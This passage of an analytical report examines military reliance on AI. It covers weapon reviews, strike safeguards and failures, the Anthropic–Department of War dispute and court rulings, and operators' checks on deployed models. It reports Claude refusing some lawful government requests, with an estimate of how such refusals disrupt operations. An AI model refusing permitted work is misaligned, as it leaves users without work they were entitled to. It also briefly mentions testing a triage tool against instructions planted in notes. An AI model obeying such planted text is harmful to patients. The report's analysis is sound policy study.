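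The rule prevents needless repeat reviews, but small changes can add up. Suppose a weapon receives an update every week and each one multiplies its rate of false identifications by 1.02. No single update looks material, yet after a year the rate is 1.02⁵², or about 2.8, times what it was when the lawyers approved the weapon. Reviewing every update would be impractical, because at ten days each the reviews would take 520 days of work a year. The army could instead compare each version with the one the lawyers reviewed, and order a new review once the total change passes a limit.

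### Who can overrule the lawyer on a strike?

Before a planned strike, a military lawyer normally examines the intelligence and the choice of weapon. The target must be military. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce it. Additional Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders.

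The commander decides and may reject a military lawyer's advice. A lawyer who thinks an attack would be illegal can take the matter to a more senior lawyer, and US personnel have to report suspected violations of the law of war. US statutes forbid anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with military lawyers' independent advice to their commanders. These are real protections, but nobody publishes the advice, and a developer would seldom learn that a commander had rejected it.

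The lawyer also depends on what the analysts and their software supply. If a model labels a school as a barracks, the lawyer may apply every rule correctly and still approve the attack. Speed makes such errors harder to catch. A system that proposes 80 targets an hour leaves one lawyer 45 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to question a label.

### Why trust the people?

Armed forces train their members in the law of war and investigate those who will handle secrets. Investigators look mainly for disloyalty, crime, debt and other signs that someone might give in to pressure. This vetting is better at identifying people who may leak documents than people who trust computer output too readily.

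Soldiers must also refuse orders that are clearly illegal. US military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses risks punishment if he is mistaken. But obedience is no defence if he knew that the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. The duty works best for orders like "shoot the prisoners". It gives little guidance to a soldier who receives a set of coordinates and can't see how they were chosen.

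Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. US military law has no separate offence of this kind, so prosecutors usually bring charges such as dereliction of duty in courts martial, the military's criminal courts.

A military can hold its own members to account even when no outsider is present. In 2012 Clint Lorance, an American lieutenant in Afghanistan, ordered his soldiers to fire on three men on a motorcycle, and two of them died. Soldiers from his own platoon reported him and testified against him, and a court martial convicted him of murder in 2013. President Trump pardoned him in 2019. A developer can take some comfort from the soldiers' conduct, but the pardon shows that the person at the top of the same chain of command can cancel the punishment.

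### Do people stay accountable when AI does part of the work?

These safeguards developed in armies where people carried out every step of an attack, and each person could notice a mistake or refuse to go on. If a plainly illegal order has to pass through five people, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If software replaces three of them, the chance falls to 51%. Real soldiers influence each other, so the first figure is probably too high, but replacing people with software still leaves fewer chances for someone to refuse.

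The military replies that people remain responsible whatever tools they use. The April doctrine holds commanders responsible regardless of any automation, and Trump's memorandum does the same for commanders and agency heads. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members will decide when to use AI-enabled systems. They therefore need to know the systems' limits and recognise when not to delegate a decision. Software could even help investigators by recording exactly which warning an officer saw and how long he looked at it.

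The reply is right about who is responsible, but punishment usually depends on what that person knew or intended. An officer who deliberately bombs a school commits a war crime, but one who bombs it because a well-tested system classified it as a barracks may have committed no crime. As the system's reputation improves, his reliance on it looks more reasonable and a conviction becomes less likely. The army can still dismiss or reprimand him for carelessness, so a developer should ask how often it does that, as well as whether its personnel are "accountable".

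### What happened when the safeguards failed?

Three American cases show how the safeguards perform under pressure. None involved a modern language model, but the Patriot air-defence system already automated much of the target identification.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Kabul drone strike, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Two British airmen and an American pilot, in two incidents | 42 people, by the hospital's count | Ten civilians, seven of them children |
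| What the rules required | Identify an aircraft as hostile, or a missile as a threat, before firing | Identify the target positively and spare hospitals | Be reasonably certain that the target was a threat |
| Official finding | Faults in identification, communications and procedure | Breaches of the law of war, but no war crime | Errors, but no breach of law |
| Punishment | No publicly reported court martial | Administrative measures against 16 people | None |

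In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying these missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had only an indirect radio link to its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system. A person approved the shot, as the rules required, but had almost no evidence independent of the system.

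Ten days later another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later reported that the system was too automatic for a war in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriots engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misidentified even one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its missile alarms. Good results in a test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would not have shown how it would perform in Iraq. A similar system defending a base today would still need realistic testing, but Directive 3000.09 would exempt it from the senior review if an operator supervised it.

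The Kunduz attack did not depend on automation. A US gunship's crew fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), mistaking it for a building several hundred metres away that they believed the Taliban held. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on a no-strike list. But the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and their data link had failed. MSF reached a US officer about ten minutes after the firing began, and by the military's account the crew kept firing for roughly another 20 minutes.

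The military's own investigation concluded that personnel had broken both their rules of engagement and the law of war. It did not call the attack a war crime, because the crew had not intended to hit a hospital. Penalties included suspensions, reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. MSF asked for an inquiry by an independent international commission, which needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and never received it. Of the three cases, Kunduz best supports more automation, because software that compared every target with the no-strike list could have warned the crew. Several experts quoted by NDTV hope AI will provide such checks.

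In August 2021, days after a suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, US forces followed a white Toyota in the city for about eight hours. They mistook the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, for a bomber. Their drone strike killed him and nine members of his family. The most senior US officer called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days after the attack, a week after the *New York Times* published evidence that Ahmadi was innocent.

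The Air Force's inspector general blamed the strike on confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, but the people watching at the time had missed the child. Commanders recommended no punishment, and the defence secretary accepted their recommendation. A developer that asked the military about the strike in the week after it would have received a confident but false answer, probably from people who believed it.

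The three cases show which failures the safeguards handle badly, but not how often strikes go wrong, since they became notorious because they went wrong. Criminal law deters deliberate murder better than it deters haste, misplaced trust in a machine or a hurried reading of a video. A developer has more reason to expect these mistakes than deliberate murder when soldiers use its model.

### What has changed since 2025?

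The department has since changed several of the bodies meant to catch such mistakes. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy. He argued that a small, insulated group of officers had been choosing its own successors, and said he wanted lawyers who gave sound advice and did not act as roadblocks. A defence secretary may reasonably want lawyers who find lawful ways to carry out a mission. But a lawyer who has seen two superiors dismissed may be slower to object, even though the laws protecting independent advice are unchanged.

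In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing, in which troops try out weapons under realistic conditions, from about 94 staff to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Directive 3000.09 relies on this kind of testing. The services can still run the tests, but they have a stake in the results because they want the weapons.

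The people who use autonomous weapons may become even more involved in testing them. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. In the meantime, one task force is set to handle operational testing, training and deployment of these weapons, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This should help soldiers' complaints reach designers quickly, but it also gives the testers a stake in the result, as Boeing's employees had when they certified their own company's aircraft.

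Hegseth's counter-drone memo also discourages caution. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using a weapon, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The department can answer that soldiers may die while waiting for approval. Still, these rules give officials a reason to approve requests before resolving their doubts.

After Kabul the department created an office and a research centre to reduce civilian harm. News organisations reported in March 2025 that it planned to close both. Hegseth was then promising to focus on lethality and loosen restrictive rules of engagement. The policy appears to have survived longer. The Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum issued in June 2026, still cites the 2023 instruction on civilian harm, and the new targeting doctrine has added material on the subject. An outsider who read only the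 documents might conclude that little had changed, but it matters more how many people remain to apply them.

During the war with Iran, a strike on a school beside a naval base in the city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. No official finding on whether AI contributed appears to be public. If the investigators publish one, a developer should look for who or what first proposed the target, how old the information about the building was, what the lawyer saw, and how long anyone spent checking it.

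## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show about deference?

AI developers seldom reveal how far they will defer to the military, but Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War put both sides' emails, memos and sworn statements before two courts. Anthropic accepted the department's judgement on most uses of its model Claude but refused to do so on two.

### How did the dispute unfold?

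American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supplier during this period.

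In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every department contract for AI services. After that, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a rule that covered all its competitors.

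Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply what national defence needs. The threat to exclude Claude as too risky to use was hard to reconcile with the threat to compel its supply as essential.

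Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

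The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. A day later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one on March 26. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other on April 8, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The appeals judges weighed limited financial harm to one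 company against the danger of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What was Anthropic's best argument?

In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote of "tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise, and he did not claim to understand war better than the military. He said the two exclusions came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including the unusual situations where they fail, which is a subject on which operators normally defer to developers.

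The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It objected to using present models this way, so better test results could in principle remove the objection. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

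Anthropic's case on surveillance was partly technical too, since it feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it mainly argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that the law "was not written to address". US agencies can often buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, although they would need one to demand similar records from a phone company. The labor of reading such records long limited what anyone could do with them. If an analyst needs an hour to build a profile of one person, profiling a million people takes 500 analysts a year. A thousand copies of a model that each need a minute per profile would finish in about 17 hours. This can become practical without any change in the law, so a promise to obey the law does not prevent it.

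That is a serious argument, but an AI developer has no special authority to make it. Voters, legislators and judges should decide whether the law protects privacy well enough, and Anthropic's knowledge of Claude helps only in judging what the technology can do. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company needs no expertise to refuse to sell something for reasons of conscience. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic was deciding what it would sell rather than trying to make the department use Claude on its terms.

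### What was the department's best argument?

Michael gave the department's position in a February interview with CBS News: "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and a court martial can punish a soldier, but nobody outside Anthropic elected its executives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* made the government's case well, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

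A commander also has to know in advance what a tool will do. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. If so, an officer facing an incoming attack might have had to call Anthropic first. Lin took this to describe how exceptions to the usage policy would work, and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions. Even so, the department had good reason to reject such a procedure.

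The model itself might also refuse. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeals court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Even rare refusals can matter in a long operation. If a model wrongly refuses one lawful request in 200, and refusals are independent, an operation that needs 100 such requests has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

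An "any lawful use" clause would not have stopped Claude from refusing lawful tasks, because the clause changes what the customer may ask for, while refusals come from the model's training. A department worried about refusals needed a promise about how often Claude would complete lawful tasks, with tests to check it. Anthropic could have made that promise for most military work while keeping both exclusions.

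The department's fear that Anthropic would add further limits is harder to answer. Michael's memo complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports identified the operation in question as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael's evidence was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another supplier. It is unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. The department's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, still warned in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). One ambiguous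 remark is weak evidence for that, but the department was planning for years of dependence, and Anthropic had changed its other policies at short notice.

Michael also said the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its existing policies on autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that the proposed wording would have let the department set the safeguards aside. The law already binds the department without such an acknowledgement. Signing one would also give a developer very little evidence of the department's intentions, because a department that planned to use every legal loophole could sign the same words as one that didn't.

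The Pentagon's refusal to sign Anthropic's version of the contract may be more informative. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or technically enforce its exclusions, so the Pentagon could have accepted them at little risk even if it meant to ignore them, but it chose to lose the model instead. That suggests it expected its own lawyers and officers to obey the contract, or at least feared a leak if they did not. Terms that an outsider cannot monitor may therefore still have some force, because people inside the institution will read them.

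### Did OpenAI's contract add anything to the law?

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and soon published parts of it. The contract includes the clause Anthropic had refused, which lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", and the published limits follow that permission.

| Published limit | What it restates | What it may add |
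|---|---|---|
| The models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The human control that the rules already require | A contractual remedy for a violation |
| The department must test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment | Directive 3000.09, in the version of January 2023 | Continued testing under the 2023 rules if the directive changes |
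| Handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and other named authorities, with no "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans | Those same authorities | Very little, since almost any legal limit is a constraint |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through bought personal data (March amendment) | Existing surveillance law, in part | A limit on bought data, which the law often lets agencies use |
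| No use by the department's intelligence agencies without a change to the contract (reported by OpenAI's chief executive in March) | Nothing | A real exclusion, until the parties agree to end it |

The first published version drew immediate criticism. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out that the extract did not give OpenAI the kind of free-standing right to forbid lawful uses that Anthropic wanted. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argued that the extract permitted domestic surveillance because it named Executive Order 12333 among the authorities. Intelligence agencies collect communications abroad under that order, and these can include Americans' messages.

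OpenAI amended the text in early March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the hurried announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording covers the tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data, which was close to Anthropic's main worry about surveillance. But it ties the prohibition to applicable law and applies only to deliberate or intentional surveillance. If an agency studied a foreign network using bought data that included 50,000 Americans, and kept the results, the department could say that the surveillance was incidental and the purchase lawful. OpenAI could answer that the amendment names bought data because the law alone doesn't forbid its use. OpenAI's reading is probably the better one because it gives the added words some purpose, but the department will be the first to apply the text.

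OpenAI also claims that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text supports this only partly. The sentence on testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the sentence on autonomous weapons has no date. It most naturally means that the models may not direct a weapon where the policy in force at the time of use requires human control. If the department removed a requirement, the limit would therefore become narrower. OpenAI could reply that courts often interpret a contract in light of the law in force when it was signed, and unpublished parts of the agreement may settle the matter. The question has practical importance because Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June.

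The dated wording may not protect much, because even the 2023 directive is vague about human judgement. OpenAI relies more on running the models itself. It deferred to the department on which uses are permissible but kept some technical control, whereas Anthropic gave up technical control and would not defer on two uses.

### Why did Judge Lin rule for Anthropic?

Lin decided the California case on August 27. The statute at issue, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that it targets covert acts and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

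Lin also examined the department's claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The government had given up its claim that Claude itself was unusually risky, so the only remaining grounds for distrust were Anthropic's questions to the department and its public explanations of why it refused the terms. She reasoned that if such conduct made a company a potential saboteur, the department could apply that label to any supplier it found too arrogant or difficult.

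The refusals did not persuade her either. The government's briefs relied on the 2025 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but she found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

Lin had to decide how far to defer to the department, which told her that predicting supply-chain risk was within its special expertise. She agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that Michael's memo rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works. The department's expertise in military threats does not extend to whether Anthropic can switch off a delivered model. Anthropic knows the answer, and a short conversation might have corrected the memo's main claim, but nobody asked Anthropic before the designation.

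The department had also skipped its own safeguards. The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no evidence that he had. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. A risk assessment warrants caution when its author has a stake in the result, whether he works for a developer or the military.

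Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She did not order the department to use Claude, and both sides accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

### Why did the appeals court rule for the department?

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media quotes a Bloomberg Law passage that mistakenly credits the majority opinion to Henderson.

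The case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the supplier's motive is irrelevant. According to RedState, Katsas considered manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, because of Anthropic's restrictions. He also wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

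| | Judge Lin, August 27 | Judge Katsas for the majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes; the statute concerns sabotage and subversion | No; it concerns what the supplier does to the product |
| Supplier's control | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, and the department tests each new one | Anthropic trains the model and could supply changed versions |
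| Past refusals | The agency used the commercial model, and Anthropic resolved the problem | They support the fear that Claude might not perform a military task |
| Trust | Criticism and hard bargaining do not make a supplier a saboteur | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic would block work it considered authorised |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No; the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of the terms |

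The judges agreed more on the facts about control than their rulings suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that in the D.C. Circuit, too, the government had abandoned its claim about deployed models. The majority held that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had also considered future models, but she gave weight to the department's power to test a new version and decline to install it.

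The judges disagreed more deeply about opacity. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable. Lin counted the same point against the department, because every large AI model is opaque. She is right that a shared defect can't by itself justify excluding one supplier. The best reply is that opacity matters more when the buyer has particular doubts about a supplier, since the buyer can't settle them by inspecting the product. But that reply works only if the buyer has good grounds for those doubts, and the judges differed on whether the department did.

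Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the statutes differ, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government had likewise told them the designations were "distinct agency actions". These differences explain how one designation could be lawful and the other unlawful, but they explain less well why the judges disagreed about retaliation, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts. The judges disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic, which looked much more like punishment than a decision about military software does.

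### Was the dissent right about "manipulate"?

Henderson argued in her dissent that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show its meaning. On this argument, sabotage, malicious functions and data theft are done behind a customer's back, while a supplier that says what its product won't do is acting openly. The text also leaves room for the majority's reading, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and the word would be unnecessary if every item already required malice.

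The consequences of the majority's reading favour Henderson. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under that reading they all manipulate their products. OpenAI, which runs and updates classifiers around the military's models, has more continuing influence over them than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department can answer that the definition is only the first step, because the secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. But the majority required little proof of either, so these requirements may not restrain a determined secretary much. A developer's safety restrictions could then last only as long as the department tolerated them, even if it had agreed to them in a contract.

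### What has happened since September?

The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, bypassed the company's right to notice and a response, and ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

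The majority treated the procedural failings as harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That reason is weak here because the department's main technical claim failed once Anthropic had a chance to answer it, although Hegseth might well have excluded the company anyway.

Former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition a week later (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because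 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are weak support for a forecast, and the court does not appear to have decided as of late November.

### Which questions about deference did the courts decide?

The courts settled some questions about the Pentagon's power over suppliers. It need not buy a model whose limits it dislikes, which Anthropic never disputed. It can't use section 3252 to treat a supplier as an adversary merely for bargaining hard and speaking publicly. But unless the full D.C. Circuit changes the result, it can exclude a supplier under section 4713 for restrictions that the supplier disclosed and adopted in good faith.

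Neither court decided whose judgement was better. No judge ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets without a person, whether surveillance law adequately protects Americans against AI, or whether the chain of command would prevent the misuse Anthropic feared. No one presented the kind of test results that could have settled the question of Claude's reliability. The majority found the department's fear reasonable, but that finding concerns how much discretion the law gives a secretary, not whether another developer would be wise to trust the department.

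The judges also said little about the "any lawful use" clause itself. They did not consider who decides whether a use is lawful when the developer and the department disagree, or what a developer could do if it learned of an unlawful use. No court has ruled on OpenAI's published limits either. Because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, nobody knows whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. If it can, a developer's refusal to defer protects the public only as long as the government chooses not to override it.

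## What must an operator check for itself?

An operator has to decide whether each model it uses is reliable enough for a particular job, which no judge in the Anthropic cases had to decide about Claude. The developer can supply evidence, but it can't decide how much risk the operator's patients or customers should bear, and it rarely sees what the operator's staff do with the model's answers.

Suppose a hospital network uses a hosted model to draft 50,000 triage summaries a month. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, the model condenses the nurse's notes and the patient's history into a paragraph, which staff read when deciding whom to treat first. A bad summary leaves out or misstates something that should have changed the patient's priority, for example that a man with a head injury takes blood thinners.

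### What do the rules require of operators?

The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, sets out what Article 26 requires of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions for use, use relevant and representative data where they control the input, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and monitor the system. If its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend that use. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) notes that they must also assign oversight to competent people and support them.

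These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The earlier date for those products was August 2, 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

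It is unclear whether the hospitals' tool would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) classify AI that prioritises patients in emergency departments as high-risk, but exempt a tool that only structures facts about casualties and does not evaluate them for triage. The Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, also exempts AI that summarises medical reports if an official must review the relevant information before deciding. But that official is deciding on healthcare benefits, presumably with more time than a triage nurse has.

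The tool would probably be exempt if it only restated recorded facts, and high-risk if it suggested how urgent each case was. A nurse's approval of the suggestion would not change the tool's classification, because human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explained. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a paragraph that opens with chest pain and mentions a severe headache in its last line affects priority without assigning one. If the tool is high-risk and the network built it on a general-purpose model, the network would probably also be the provider, and would have to write the instructions it must follow.

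US federal agencies already have detailed duties to check the AI they use. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, issued a memo on agencies' use of AI and gave them a year to comply. The memo covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment qualifies, whether or not a person oversees the decision. A veterans' hospital would therefore have to test a triage tool before using it and monitor it for changes afterwards. If the hospital could not inspect the model, it could send test cases to the service and study the answers, or give the vendor its test data and obtain the results.

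The memo also makes an agency official answerable by requiring that official to sign to accept the risk. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool must examine the agency's assessment of the tool's effects. An agency that cannot follow the required practices must safely stop using the tool, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. OMB exempts small, short pilots that the chief AI officer approves.

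Banks have less guidance on language models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks validate the models they buy and compare the results with what later happened, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. It warns that a sound model can still be risky if people misapply it. But it excludes generative AI, including language models, because the technology is new and changing fast. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. For now, a bank that buys a language model has to decide how much of the guidance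 to apply.

### Assumptions of use

Car makers have a method for relying on parts designed without a specific vehicle in mind. A company that makes microcontrollers, the small computers that run a car's brakes or airbags, often does not know which cars will use them. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions of use, including what the vehicle will require of the part, the conditions the part will operate in, and the protections the rest of the vehicle will provide.

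The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, then checks each assumption. If one is false, the integrator must change the vehicle, have the part changed, or show that the difference does not affect safety. Suppose the supplier assumes that a separate circuit will restart a frozen microcontroller within 10 milliseconds. A car maker whose circuit takes 50 milliseconds cannot rely on the supplier's safety argument as it stands, even though the microcontroller performs as the supplier claimed.

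A developer's system card is the closest equivalent an AI operator gets, but developers seldom list their assumptions of use. The hospital network has to work them out from the descriptions of the tests and ask the developer to confirm the list. For the triage tool it might look like this:

| Assumption behind the developer's results | How the network confirms it | What it does if the assumption is false |
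|---|---|---|
| The network uses the version and settings that the developer tested | Compares its own version and settings with the card | Asks for results on its own version, or disregards the card's results |
| The notes are complete, typed and in a language the developer tested | Samples a month of notes from every hospital | Keeps other notes out of the tool |
| Nobody has hidden instructions to the model in the notes | Finds out whether patients can enter text themselves | Keeps patients' text separate and tests with planted instructions |
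| Someone reads the original notes before acting | Watches triage on several shifts, including nights | Plans as though nobody will catch an error |
| Staff can correct an error before it does harm | Traces what happens in the hour after a summary appears | Limits the tool to less urgent patients |

The assumption that someone reads the original notes is probably the weakest, because the network bought the tool so that staff wouldn't have to read them. An operator often discovers such a conflict only when it writes the assumptions down.

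The method works less well for language models than for car parts. A microcontroller has a limited set of inputs, and its maker can describe most of the ways it fails. Nobody can list every kind of note a nurse might write, so the hospital could confirm all five assumptions and still encounter a failure that neither it nor the developer anticipated. Confirming assumptions helps the hospital decide which of the developer's results it can use, but the hospital still has to test the finished tool.

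### Which claims can the hospital accept?

The network can accept a claim from the developer if a falsehood would be obvious or if little depends on the claim. It needs outside evidence if it cannot observe the matter itself and the developer has an interest in the answer. It should test locally whatever depends on its own notes, patients and staff.

| Developer's claim | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
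| The service accepts notes up to a stated length | Accept | Staff would notice at once if it didn't |
| The model is dangerously good at hacking | Accept | The claim partly goes against the developer's interest, and the network could not test it better |
| The developer does not train models on patients' records | Accept with outside evidence | The network cannot see the training data; it needs a contractual promise and an independent audit |
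| The developer follows its safety framework | Accept with outside evidence | Only someone with access to internal records can check |
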